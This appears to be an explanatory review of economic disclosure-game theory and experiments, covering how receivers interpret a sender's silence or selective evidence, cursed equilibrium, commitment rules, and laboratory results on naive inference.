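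Vague evidence can serve a buyer better than exact proof of her value. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from £0 to £1 and the product costs nothing to make. A seller who learns nothing charges 50p, and half of the buyers purchase. Now suppose that buyers with values below 50p prove only that their values are below 50p. The seller does best to charge them 25p, and half of them buy, so he earns more and those who buy gain too. Buyers with higher values still pay 50p, so one who would have paid 90p has no reason to prove her value. If a buyer sends any other message, the seller can assume the highest value consistent with it.

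Ali and colleagues prove a general result for games that meet three conditions. First, the sender must never do better by fully revealing her type than by leaving the receiver with any belief that still allows for it. Second, every message must have a worst-case type, one that no sender able to send the message would rather be mistaken for than reveal her own. Third, the range of types must be continuous, and it must be possible to adjust the receiver's beliefs slightly without changing his best response much.

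Under these conditions, the disclosure game has equilibria with average payoffs arbitrarily close to any pair that a sender could produce by committing to a disclosure plan in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion. Milgrom's sales game fails the first condition, because a salesman with an excellent product gains by proving its quality.

Some of the possible outcomes are bad for the sender. A customer who can show an insurer her genetic test results may end up better or worse off than if the law banned insurers from using them. Ali and colleagues conclude that the case for a ban depends on which equilibrium the market would reach.

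### Experiments run in secret

So far the sender has started with his evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), he produces it himself. He commits to one public experiment, then may run more in private and show only the results he likes. The receiver doesn't know how many he can run. Dai and colleagues have in mind drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can also run unregistered ones after a drug is approved. These companies sometimes conceal or delay unfavourable results even though the law requires them to report them.

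Their main example can be restated using a drug with a one-in-four chance of being good. A doctor prescribes none if she thinks the chance is below 1/3, a moderate amount if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and a lot if it is higher. The company earns 0, 2 or 3 respectively. With no secret trials, its best public trial passes every good drug and two-thirds of bad ones. A pass raises the doctor's estimate to exactly 1/3, just enough for a moderate prescription. Three-quarters of drugs pass, so the company earns 1.5 on average.

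Now suppose that half of all companies can secretly run a second trial that shows for certain whether the drug is good. If its drug passed the first trial, such a company would run the second but publish the result only if the drug was good. A doctor who sees just the first pass has to allow for a hidden failure. Her estimate falls to 1/5, and she doesn't prescribe the drug. Dai and colleagues show that no equilibrium of this game gives the company its full 1.5.

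If the doctor knew exactly how many extra trials the company could run, the company could solve the problem by running that many meaningless ones and publishing them all, because she would then know that nothing was missing. As in Dye's model, the problem arises because she is unsure how much evidence there could be. When she is almost sure of the number, the company gets close to its full payoff in some equilibrium.

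Secret experiments also do no harm if, after the public result, the sender has nothing to gain from further evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor already wins a conviction whenever his investigation incriminates the defendant. Proof of guilt would gain him nothing more, so the judge has no reason to suspect him of looking for it and hiding what he found.

A sender can restore trust by choosing a tougher experiment first. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) considers a professor who wants a pay raise from a dean. The dean thinks there is a one-in-five chance that his research is good. If she could see every test he ran, he would choose one that all good research and three-eighths of bad research would pass, and a pass would earn him a small raise. But if he can test in secret, she will suspect that he then ran a second test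 to try for a big raise and failed. He does better with a first test that only one-sixteenth of bad research would pass. Passing it earns the big raise at once, so he has no reason to run a second test, and the dean learns more than if she could watch him.

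## How a naive receiver changes what senders reveal

A rational receiver may not know what a particular silent sender is hiding, but her beliefs about silent senders are correct on average. A naive receiver thinks too well of them because she doesn't fully consider why they stay silent. Senders with poor evidence can then profit from hiding it, even if disclosure is free and everyone knows they have it.

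A receiver can misread silence, by not asking why the sender showed nothing, or misread evidence that he did show, for example by overlooking it. Senders hide more when receivers misread silence, but they may hide less when receivers overlook evidence.

### Cursed equilibrium

The best-known model of the first mistake grew out of research on auctions. When companies bid for an oil field without knowing exactly what it is worth, the winner is usually the one with the most optimistic estimate, and it often pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, trace it to a more general error. In their model, people correctly predict how often others will act in a certain way, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know.

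A player's *cursedness*, χ (chi), measures the size of this mistake on a scale from 0 to 1. When the sender stays silent, a receiver with cursedness χ gives weight χ to what she believed before the game and weight 1 − χ to what a rational receiver would conclude. She is fully rational if χ is 0 and learns nothing from silence if χ is 1.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a version of Akerlof's used-car market. Half the cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone. The rest are worth $3,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to their owners. At a fixed price of $1,000, only owners of lemons want to sell, so a rational buyer refuses. A buyer with cursedness χ thinks there is a χ/2 chance that the car on offer is a good one, so she expects it to be worth $1,500χ to her. If χ is above 2/3, she buys and always gets a lemon.

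The same mistake prevents unraveling. Suppose the state is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the sender always has evidence of it, and the receiver guesses the state. If senders below some threshold t stay silent, their true average is t/2, while the average of all states is 1/2. The receiver's guess after silence is therefore

χ/2 + (1 − χ)t/2.

A sender whose state is exactly t must be indifferent between showing it and staying silent, so this guess must equal t. Doubling both sides gives 2t = χ + t − χt, and hence

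t = χ/(1 + χ).

Eyster and Rabin derive the mirror image of this formula for a politician who wants voters to make a low guess about how old she was when she last did something unseemly. Their definition of cursed equilibrium applies only to games in which every type of player has the same actions available, but in a disclosure game only a sender with a 3 can show a 3. They therefore extend the definition by assuming that the receiver believes any evidence she sees and misreads only silence.

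The table compares three receivers. The senders' gain is the average over all senders, relative to full disclosure. The receiver's loss is her expected squared error.

| χ | Senders who stay silent | Guess after silence | True average of silent senders | Senders' gain | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None above 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Below 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.012 |
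| 1 | Below 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.042 |

Senders with the lowest states gain the most from staying silent. With a fully cursed receiver, a sender whose state is 0 gains 0.5, one whose state is 0.45 gains 0.05, and those above 0.5 gain nothing.

The naive receiver's loss is t³/3. A rational receiver facing the same silent senders would guess t/2 and lose only t³/12. So a quarter of the naive receiver's loss comes from not seeing the evidence, and the rest comes from drawing the wrong conclusion from silence.

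Mild naivety may not change what senders disclose when there are only a few possible states. In the number game from 1 to 5, suppose the receiver's cursedness is 1/4 and only senders with a 1 stay silent. She guesses 1.5 after silence, a quarter of the way from 1 to the overall average of 3. A sender with a 2 still does better by showing it, so only senders with a 1 stay silent, but each earns 50p more than he would from a rational receiver.

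A researcher can't tell that receivers are naive just from how much evidence senders hide. If a receiver has cursedness 1/2, senders hide every state below 1/3. In Dye's model, where some senders have no evidence, the threshold is also 1/3 when the receiver is perfectly rational and one sender in four lacks evidence. In general, cursedness χ has the same effect on the threshold as a share χ² of senders without evidence. When the threshold is 1/3, both receivers respond to silence by guessing 1/3, which is the true average for silent senders in Dye's model but twice the true average when the receiver is naive.

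### Sophisticated receivers in the same audience

A sender often addresses naive and sophisticated receivers together, as a restaurant does through its front window. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, study a sender who wants to raise his audience's average guess. Their example is a manager who wants a high share price, which reflects the beliefs of both attentive and inattentive investors.

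Suppose half the audience is fully naive, the other half is rational, and everyone notices evidence when the sender shows it. The sender then hides states below 1/3. After silence, the naive half guesses 1/2 and the rational half guesses 1/6, so the average guess is 1/3. The share of naive receivers therefore affects the threshold in the same way as χ does with a single receiver.

The rational receivers now have an expected squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.040 for the naive ones. If the sender could tell the two groups apart, he would show everything to the rational receivers, whose error would fall to 0, and hide every state below 1/2 from the naive ones, whose error would rise to 0.042. Rational receivers therefore lose evidence because naive ones are in the audience. The naive receivers gain very little, because the additional states they see are between 1/3 and 1/2, where their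 guess of 1/2 was already close.

### Evidence that receivers overlook

Hirshleifer and colleagues also model the second mistake. Let D be the share of the audience that notices evidence when the sender shows it, and W the share that works out what silence implies. Everyone else goes on expecting the average state. A sender at the threshold is indifferent when his audience's average guess is the same either way:

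(1 − D)/2 + Dt = (1 − W)/2 + Wt/2, so t = (D − W)/(2D − W).

If everyone notices evidence but only half the audience considers what silence implies, the disclosure threshold is 1/3, as before. If only three-quarters notice evidence, the threshold falls to 1/4. If only half do, it falls to 0 and every sender discloses. A sender with a poor result loses less by showing it when much of the audience won't notice it.

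An audience can therefore be badly informed even when senders disclose everything. This happens when only half the audience notices evidence and half considers what silence implies, which gives an average squared error of 0.042. If everyone notices evidence and half still considers what silence implies, the error falls to 0.022, even though senders hide the lowest third of states.

Hirshleifer and colleagues assume that people notice evidence at least as often as they think about silence, because something that happens attracts more attention than something that doesn't. They show that when people notice evidence strictly more often, they overrate senders on average. Attention can also depend on timing. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite evidence that companies are much more likely to announce bad earnings news on Fridays, when share prices respond less to it at first.

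Attention is limited, so one disclosure can distract people from another subject. News of an acquisition, for example, may stop investors from noticing that the company missed its earnings forecast. In one version of the model, two senders disclose about different subjects, and observers can attend to only one subject at a time. Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that disclosure on one subject can discourage disclosure on the other, and that a law requiring more disclosure can make observers' beliefs less accurate.

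An investor may also read a figure without asking how the company chose it. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, consider "pro forma" earnings, which companies calculate in their own way instead of following the standard accounting rules. Some investors in the model forget that a company can adjust these figures to look better, so they overvalue it. The figures can still bring share prices closer to what the companies are worth.

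### Other explanations of naivety

Cursedness describes how badly a receiver misreads silence but doesn't explain why. *Level-k* models attribute the mistake to limited strategic reasoning. Each player assumes that the other reasons one step less than she does, and a player at the lowest level doesn't reason strategically at all.

In the game with states from 0 to 1, a receiver at the lowest level of reasoning treats silence as uninformative and guesses 1/2. A sender who expects this guess hides every state below 1/2, and a receiver who expects the sender to do so responds to silence by guessing 1/4. Each further round of reasoning halves the guess again, as with the price of the silent firm in Jiang's example, but here each player stops after a few steps.

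The lowest-level receiver in a level-k model guesses exactly what a fully cursed receiver would. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, therefore treat the two as a single naive belief in their experiments with a number game. At higher levels, level-k and cursed equilibrium differ. In a cursed equilibrium the sender knows how the receiver will respond, so the receiver always overrates senders who choose to hide. A level-k receiver who guesses 1/4 is right on average if the sender expected her to guess 1/2. The sender's mistake then hurts him. With a state of 0.4, he stays silent in the hope of a 0.5 and gets 0.25 instead of the 0.4 he would have got by disclosing.

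Another possibility is that people apply an interpretation that works well in one situation to a different one. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, call this *coarse thinking*. A coarse thinker puts similar situations into one category and interprets a message the same way in all of them. Her estimate is a weighted average of what the message would imply in each situation. One of their examples is a shampoo advertised with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle." The company's spokesman admitted that silk does nothing for hair, but buyers who value silky hair may also value silk in shampoo.

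Coarse thinking can lead senders with good evidence to stay silent. Mullainathan and colleagues model a mutual fund that can leave its past returns out of its advertisements but can't fake them. The returns are unrelated to the fund's quality. Investors think of the fund as an opportunity to grab if an advertisement mentions returns, and as a professional adviser, like a doctor, if it doesn't. After the market has risen, opportunities look attractive, so every fund reports its returns, including the poor ones. After the market has fallen, no fund reports its returns, even if they were good, so an investor who took a fund's silence as a sign of poor returns would be wrong.

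A cursed receiver misjudges silence and needs to be more suspicious, but more suspicion would not help a coarse thinker who has put the fund in the wrong category.

Researchers also disagree about whether cursedness should apply to silence. Cohen and Li (2022) propose a revised version in which players neglect information from hypothetical events but draw inferences from events they observe. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction has to imagine winning when she bids, whereas a diner sees the blank window before she orders. If a blank window counts as an observed event, the diner should draw the right conclusion. Eyster and Rabin also suspected that people are less likely to ignore the meaning of actions they have seen. But Hirshleifer and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people respond more to things that happen than to things that don't, so a diner may not register a missing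 sticker as an event.

### A rule of always assuming the worst

A receiver who reasons poorly about silence could simply assume the worst about every silent sender. If senders always have evidence and know she does this, everyone with a state above 0 discloses and she makes no errors.

If senders don't know about the rule and still expect her to guess 1/2, they hide every state below 1/2. The hidden states average 1/4, so her guess of 0 is as far from that average as a guess of 1/2 would be, and her expected squared error is 0.042, the same as when she was fully naive.

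The rule also fails if many senders have nothing to show. Suppose that only half of them have evidence, as in the example of Dye's model. The receiver's expected squared error then depends on her guess after silence:

- **Worst-case rule (guess 0):** Every sender with evidence discloses, so she makes no error about them. For those without evidence, the average squared error is 1/3. The total is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 0.167.
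- **Full naivety (guess 1/2):** Senders with evidence hide states below 1/2, which costs her 1/24 on average over that group. For those without evidence, the average is 1/12. The total is 1/2 × 1/24 + 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/16, or 0.0625.
- **Rational equilibrium (guess t = 0.414):** Senders with evidence hide states below t, at a cost of t³/3, or 0.024. For those without evidence, the average is 1/12 + (1/2 − t)², or 0.091. Half of each comes to about 0.057.

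About 0.042 of each total is unavoidable, because half the senders have no evidence and the receiver can do no better than guess 1/2 for them. Under the worst-case rule, every sender who has evidence discloses it, but the receiver underrates those without evidence by 1/2 on average. A fully naive receiver does nearly as well as a rational one here because most silent senders have no evidence.

| Share of senders with evidence | Worst-case rule | Fully naive receiver | Rational equilibrium |
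|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Nine in ten | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.019 |
| Half | 0.167 | 0.0625 | 0.057 |

The worst-case rule does better than full naivety only if more than six in seven senders have evidence. A receiver's skepticism should therefore depend on how often senders have evidence. A diner in England who assumed that every restaurant without a sticker in its window had scored 0 would be unfair to owners who never received one, and she would avoid some good restaurants.

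### Choosing a rule in advance

The best rule lies somewhere between these extremes. When half the senders have evidence, suppose the receiver commits to guessing g after silence, and senders know it. Those with evidence hide states below g, so her expected squared error is

g³/6 + 1/2 × [1/12 + (1/2 − g)²].

This is smallest when g² + 2g − 1 = 0, the same equation that gives the rational equilibrium. The best guess she could promise in advance is therefore 0.414, which is also what a rational receiver would guess without promising anything. A slightly lower guess would persuade a few more senders to disclose, but their states are so close to 0.414 that her guess was already nearly right for them.

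Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein were the first to ask whether a listener gains by committing to a rule. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), a speaker wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts, and the listener can check only one. The rule determines which fact she checks and whether she then accepts, and the best rule gives her the highest chance of deciding correctly. Their 2006 paper, *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, is closer to a disclosure game. The facts determine which statements the speaker can make, and the listener's rule determines which of these persuade her.

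Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, show that commitment makes no difference to the outcome in a broad class of disclosure games. In these games, the sender always wants a higher reward and can show all of his evidence, and the receiver wants the reward to be as close as possible to what the sender deserves. Hart et al. also assume a slight bias towards telling the whole truth, which excludes some implausible equilibria.

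In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30. In equilibrium the last group says nothing, and the dean pays 50 to everyone who shows no evidence, which is the average value of the two silent groups. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, she would have to pay them at least as much as those who show none. Professors worth 30 would then earn at least as much as those worth 60, and she does better to pay both groups 50.

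Commitment can help if different senders want different things. In another of their examples, half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have evidence that they are worth 30. Those with bad evidence now want a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment they hide their evidence and everyone gets 45, which is 15 away from what each is worth. Suppose instead that the dean promises 35 to professors who reveal bad evidence and 65 to those who stay silent. Both salaries are 15 away from 50, so a professor with bad evidence has no reason to hide it, and each salary is now only 5 away from the professor's worth. The promise has to be binding, because the dean would prefer to pay 30 and 60 once she knows which professors have bad evidence.

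Hart and colleagues apply their main result to the right to silence. American judges and juries may not count a defendant's refusal to give information against him. Hart and colleagues argue that courts should allow inferences from silence, because the best rule in these games is the same as the equilibrium, in which the receiver makes such inferences. Their argument depends on jurors drawing conclusions of the right strength. The dean pays 50 for silence, although some silent professors are worth only 30. A jury that always assumed the worst would treat many defendants with nothing to show as if they were hiding something.

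Commitment is more useful to a naive receiver, because she would otherwise guess too high after silence. If nine in ten senders have evidence, committing to the best fixed guess after silence cuts a fully naive receiver's expected error from 0.046 to 0.019. If all of them have it, the error falls from 0.042 to 0. Anyone who knows how often senders have evidence can work out the best guess for her, so she doesn't have to understand the reasoning. But she believes that silent senders are average, so the guess will seem too low to her each time she uses it, and she may abandon it unless she is bound to it.

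Whoever sets the rule also needs a good estimate of how common evidence is. Someone who thinks nine in ten senders have it would set the guess at 0.24. If only half do, the receiver's expected error is 0.078, worse than if she had stayed fully naive.

A similar problem arises when senders can exaggerate as well as hide. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, build on later work by Glazer and Rubinstein on speakers who can lie only within limits. The principle's name comes from the historian Baruch Halpern's way of reading an Assyrian king's boasts. Halpern assumes that each boast has some basis in fact and looks for the least the king could have done to justify making it. For example, a claim to have conquered Egypt might mean that the king raided a border post.

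This extends the skeptical inference to claims that are partly false, but the listener has to know how far the speaker's claims can depart from the truth. Conradie and colleagues also consider speakers who mislead her about this limit, like a conjuror who lets the audience think it has spotted the trick. A sender in a disclosure game could gain in the same way by making evidence seem scarcer than it is. If every sender has evidence but the receiver believes that only half do, she guesses 0.414 after silence, and any sender whose state is lower than that gains by hiding the evidence.

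## What experiments and market data show about reading silence

Jin and colleagues tested the number game on 324 people, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each person played 45 rounds, which gave 7,290 pairings. In every round, a computer paired the players at random and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5. The receiver saw either the number or a blank, then guessed the number to the nearest half. The instructions made clear that a blank could only mean the sender had chosen not to report.

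Senders again earned more for a higher guess, and receivers earned 110 points minus a penalty of 20 points for an error of 1, 53 for an error of 2 and 93 for an error of 3. The rules excluded the rational reasons for silence, because reporting was free, senders couldn't lie, and receivers knew that every sender had a number and wanted a high guess. In the game's only sequential equilibrium, senders report every number above 1 and receivers guess 1 after silence.

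The players partly followed this prediction. Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11.0% of the 1s. Jin and colleagues ran three versions of the game. In the first, players kept one role throughout and got no feedback on the results of each round. In the second, they changed roles at random, also without feedback. In the third, they changed roles and learned the secret number, the receiver's guess and their own earnings after every round.

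| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Reporting rate for a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Reporting rate for a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Reporting rate for a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Reporting rate for a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Reporting rate for a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
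| True average of unreported numbers | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news, guessing below the 3 that someone who ignored it would have guessed. But without feedback, their guesses were still about half a point too high. On average, they behaved like a receiver with a cursedness (χ) of about 0.4, who puts 40% weight on the belief that silence carries no information.

### Senders judged their audience well

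In the fixed-role sessions, receivers guessed 2.24 on average when the sender stayed silent. Their average guess was 3.00 when the sender reported a 3, 2.20 for a 2 and 1.25 for a 1. To get the highest guesses, senders should therefore have reported every 3, 4 and 5 and hidden every 1, while the choice hardly mattered for a 2. Senders did roughly this, and were divided only over the 2s.

Jin and colleagues measured how much less players' choices earned than the best available choices would have, given how the other side behaved. The shortfall was 5% to 7% for senders, and 10% to 13% for receivers in rounds where the sender stayed silent.

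Senders also had a good idea of how receivers would respond to silence. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked them what receivers had guessed, on average, when the sender stayed silent. Senders in the fixed-role sessions said 2.27, and the actual average was 2.24. In the sessions with changing roles and no feedback, they said 2.14, compared with an actual 2.28. More than 85% of senders' decisions to report or stay silent fitted these beliefs. Most of the hiding therefore looks like a reasonable response to receivers who were too trusting, rather than a failure to understand the game.

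In the changing-role sessions, participants played both parts, but as a group they were shrewd as senders and naive as receivers. By the fifth round, about 94% of them would be expected to have played both roles. Playing both didn't make them noticeably more skeptical. Without feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.28 when roles changed and 2.24 when they were fixed. Jin and colleagues show the asymmetry for the group, not for individuals, so the best senders may also have been the best receivers.

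The sender's task is easier than the receiver's. A sender who has a 2 needs only a rough idea of what receivers guess after silence, to compare with 2. A receiver has to imagine what a sender would do with each of the five numbers the sender might have, then average the ones the sender would hide. Jin and colleagues suggest that this hypothetical thinking is the harder part, and cite voting experiments in which people also struggled with it.

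### What receivers got wrong

Receivers' stated beliefs help explain their guesses. Jin and colleagues asked them how often senders had reported each number. In the fixed-role sessions, receivers estimated that senders with a 2 had reported it 27% of the time, when the true rate was 42%, and they also underestimated the rate for 3s. Someone who thinks most senders with middling numbers keep quiet will expect a silent sender to have a middling number. Receivers were not rewarded for the accuracy of these estimates, but the estimates were closely related to their guesses during the game.

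A receiver might also guess high because she misunderstands the rules or feels sorry for the sender, who loses 29 points when she correctly guesses 1. Jin and colleagues estimated both effects from rounds in which the sender had reported his number, so the receiver had no silence to interpret. About 5% to 11% of guesses in those rounds looked random, and fairness seemed to affect about 4%. These effects were much too small to explain the guesses after silence.

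They then added a weight on the naive belief that all five numbers are equally likely after silence, which is equivalent to χ. Any weight between 0.04 and 0.59 fitted the data for the fixed-role group as a whole, and with feedback the range was 0.001 to 0.14. The ranges are wide because receivers could guess only in half points, so many different beliefs lead to the same guess. Most individual estimates were close to 0 or close to 1, so the average of 0.4 comes largely from mixing people who interpreted silence well with people who hardly interpreted it at all. A sender in this game therefore faced something like the mixed audience that Hirshleifer and colleagues describe, although he met its members one at a time.

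Higher stakes didn't clearly help receivers. After the 45 rounds, players in the fixed-role sessions made one more decision for ten times the usual points. Each receiver faced a computer that repeated a real sender's silence from an earlier round. Receivers lost 9.3% of the best available earnings, compared with 10.5% before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Senders in a similar task reduced their loss from 5.5% to 3.4%.

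The result also held with more than five numbers. Another 84 people played with numbers from 1 to 10, without feedback. After silence, they guessed 3.42 on average, when the true average was 2.62. Jin and colleagues also tested 212 people at New York University, who guessed 2.08 on average when the true average was 1.63.

Jin and colleagues ran small follow-up tests with some of these New York participants to see whether caution or kindness was raising their guesses. A cautious receiver might guess slightly high to avoid a large loss if the hidden number is a 4 or 5, but this should raise the best guess only from about 1.62 to 1.67. Among 35 people whose attitude to risk could be measured, those who disliked risk more didn't guess significantly higher. Another 26 guessed again in a round where no sender stood to gain. If kindness had been raising their guesses, they should have guessed lower,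 but their average guess rose by 0.2, which could easily be chance. Both tests are too small to rule out a modest effect.

A receiver who followed the theory and guessed 1 after every silence would have done fairly well. Based on the reporting rates in the fixed-role sessions, she would have earned about 92 points a round, compared with about 75 for always guessing 3 and about 95 for the best fixed guess, 1.5. Her guesses would have been too low on average because senders also hid many 2s and some 3s, but she would have lost far fewer points than a completely naive receiver.

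### What players learned from feedback

Feedback after each round almost eliminated receivers' tendency to overestimate withheld numbers. In the first 15 rounds with feedback, receivers guessed 2.19 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50, when the true average was 1.46. As receivers grew warier, senders disclosed more, until they were hiding little besides the 1s. In the fixed-role sessions without feedback, receivers' average guess fell only from 2.33 to 2.18 over the same period, while the true average fell from 1.81 to 1.59, so their guesses were further off at the end than at the start.

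Jin and colleagues traced the improvement to how receivers responded to individual mistakes. A receiver who had just learned that her guess was too high tended to guess lower the next time a sender stayed silent. Receivers without feedback also guessed lower after guessing too high, probably in part because very high guesses are usually followed by more ordinary ones, but the drop was much larger with feedback.

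General information about senders was less useful. After 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed players in the changing-role sessions how many times senders had reported and hidden each number, then had them play five more rounds. Players could calculate the average hidden number exactly from these counts. Yet their guesses after silence rose slightly, and neither that change nor the change in disclosure was significant. The fuller results don't support an early VoxEU column about the experiments, which had called this kind of information effective and a realistic way to educate consumers.

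The difference may be how much the receiver has to work out from the information. A receiver who guesses 3 and then sees a 1 knows at once that she guessed too high, but one who reads that senders reported 42% of the 2s and 82% of the 3s still has to calculate from those rates the average of the numbers they didn't report. The VoxEU column mentions evidence that receivers had trouble both predicting what senders would do and drawing the right conclusion from it.

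Few markets provide feedback as quickly as the laboratory did. Jin and colleagues contrast a cereal's crunchiness, which a buyer discovers by eating it, with the fat content of a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. A diner who ate in a dirty restaurant and felt fine learns nothing about what it means when a restaurant doesn't post its hygiene grade.

### Markets with competing buyers

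Earlier experiments came much closer to the theory. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, set up laboratory markets in which a seller knew an item's quality and buyers did not. The seller could reveal the quality or leave the buyers to bid blind. A model in which buyers assume the worst about blind items eventually predicted behavior well. The price and quality of blind items fell over time, and by the end the items generally went to the buyers who valued them most.

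Competition between buyers is one difference from the number game, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself. In an auction, the buyer with the most optimistic view of a blind item tends to win it. One naive bidder among several skeptical ones could therefore keep the price of blind items high, which would reward sellers for hiding. Jin and colleagues make the related objection that auctions leave room for other biases to affect what sellers disclose. Competition could help in the longer run because the naive bidder overpays and can then learn from the loss or run out of money.

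Experience explains these results more directly. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, review the earlier experiments and conclude that Forsythe and colleagues saw departures from full disclosure mostly disappear as players learned, as did Jin and colleagues in their sessions with feedback. They say the same of a 1991 market experiment by Ronald King and David Wallin. They also cite a study by Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos of American streetcar companies in the 1890s, where learning increased disclosure.

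*Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown* (King and Wallin, 1991) reports a second market experiment, in which buyers could not be sure that the seller had any information. Under this condition, as in Dye's model, the theory predicts that some sellers with bad news will hide it, so full disclosure would have been evidence against the theory. According to Farina and Leccese, the results broadly matched this prediction, as did those of a later experiment by Dickhaut and colleagues.

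Senders can also depart from the theory when no receiver is naive. In an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), workers could reveal information about themselves to an employer played by a computer that followed a fixed rule. Unraveling was incomplete even though the computer could not misread silence. Some senders in other experiments may therefore hide information because they don't think the problem through or because they dislike disclosing. But Jin and colleagues' results suggest that most senders in the number game were responding to what receivers did.

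### More than one number to hide

Silence might be easier to interpret when the sender reveals something else. If a company reports its sales in New York but not in Boston, people may wonder why it left Boston out. Farina and Leccese tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland, who played 50 rounds in fixed roles without feedback. Half played a game like the one Jin and colleagues used. The other half played a version in which the sender had two independent numbers and could show both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number.

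Senders disclosed low numbers more often when they had two numbers than when they had one. They showed 51% of the 2s, compared with 29% in the one-number game, and 16% of the 1s, compared with 6%. Rates for the 3s, 4s and 5s hardly changed. In more than a third of rounds, senders showed exactly one of their two numbers, and the hidden number was almost never higher than the one shown. In theory, a sender who shows one number should hide the other only if it is a 1, but in about half of these rounds the hidden number was higher than 1.

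Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden number when the other number was shown. Farina and Leccese paid senders for accurate predictions of what receivers would guess, and the predictions averaged 1.97 if both numbers stayed hidden and 1.75 for a number hidden beside one that was shown. Receivers' actual guesses about a hidden number were higher, averaging 2.58 in the two-number game and 2.25 in the one-number game, and their stated beliefs showed no sign of greater suspicion. The senders who revealed 2s were protecting themselves from skepticism that receivers didn't have, and most would have earned more by hiding them.

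This result complicates any attempt to judge receivers by what senders reveal, because disclosure rose while receivers became, if anything, more gullible. The table gives a rough measure of gullibility in each version of the game, namely the cursedness a single receiver would need to make the average guess after silence. Any overestimate counts as naivety in these figures, even if it came from confusion or kindness.

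| Experiment | Average guess after silence | True average | Implied χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, fixed roles, no feedback | 2.24 | 1.73 | 0.40 |
| The same, changing roles, no feedback | 2.28 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| The same, changing roles, last 15 rounds with feedback | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.02 |
| The same, numbers from 1 to 10, no feedback | 3.42 | 2.62 | 0.28 |
| Farina and Leccese, one number, no feedback | 2.25 | 1.79 | 0.38 |
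| The same, two numbers, no feedback | 2.58 | 1.87 | 0.63 |

Doubling the range of numbers didn't make receivers more naive by this measure, but adding a second number did. A receiver can reason about a wider range just as before, but with two numbers she also has to ask why the sender showed one and not the other, which apparently few receivers did.

### Cherry-picked evidence

A sender with plenty of evidence can mislead without staying silent, by showing only the favorable pieces. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested Milgrom's case of a salesman who can show only some of his data. Their 414 participants, students at Columbia and New York University, played 30 rounds with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. A red urn held mostly good balls, with 45% marked A and 10% marked D. A yellow urn had those two percentages reversed,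 and the remaining balls in both urns were marked B or C. The sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to the receiver. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher that probability was.

Farina and colleagues varied how many balls the sender had (N) and the maximum he could show (K). K was one in some sessions and three in others, and N was equal to K, ten, or fifty. Everyone knew both numbers.

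Suppose the receiver sees a single A. If the sender had only one ball, the chance that the urn is red is 45/(45 + 10), or 82%, which matched the average guess. If the sender had fifty balls, he would have an A to show 99.5% of the time even if the urn were yellow. A receiver who expects every sender to show his best ball should then treat an A as almost no evidence and put the chance near 50%. Receivers put it at 64%. They understood that the sender was choosing from a larger supply, but didn't fully allow for it.

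The theory also predicts how senders respond to having more evidence. When senders in the experiment could show all their balls, they showed only about two-thirds of them, so silence was common. When they had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they filled at least 95% of the available places and relied on selecting which balls to show. In all six versions, the most common kind of sender came close to showing his best balls.

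Receivers misjudged silence and selective disclosure to a similar extent. Compared with the best guess given what senders actually did, their guesses were 10 to 15 points too high (out of 100) when a sender who could have shown everything showed nothing, and 5 to 12 points too high when a sender cherry-picked which balls to show. Guesses were more accurate when the sender showed every ball he had, at 5 points too high with one ball and about right with three. Selective disclosure caused more error overall because receivers saw it in nearly every round when evidence was plentiful. Complete silence was most common in the one-ball game, and even there they saw it in only about a third of rounds.

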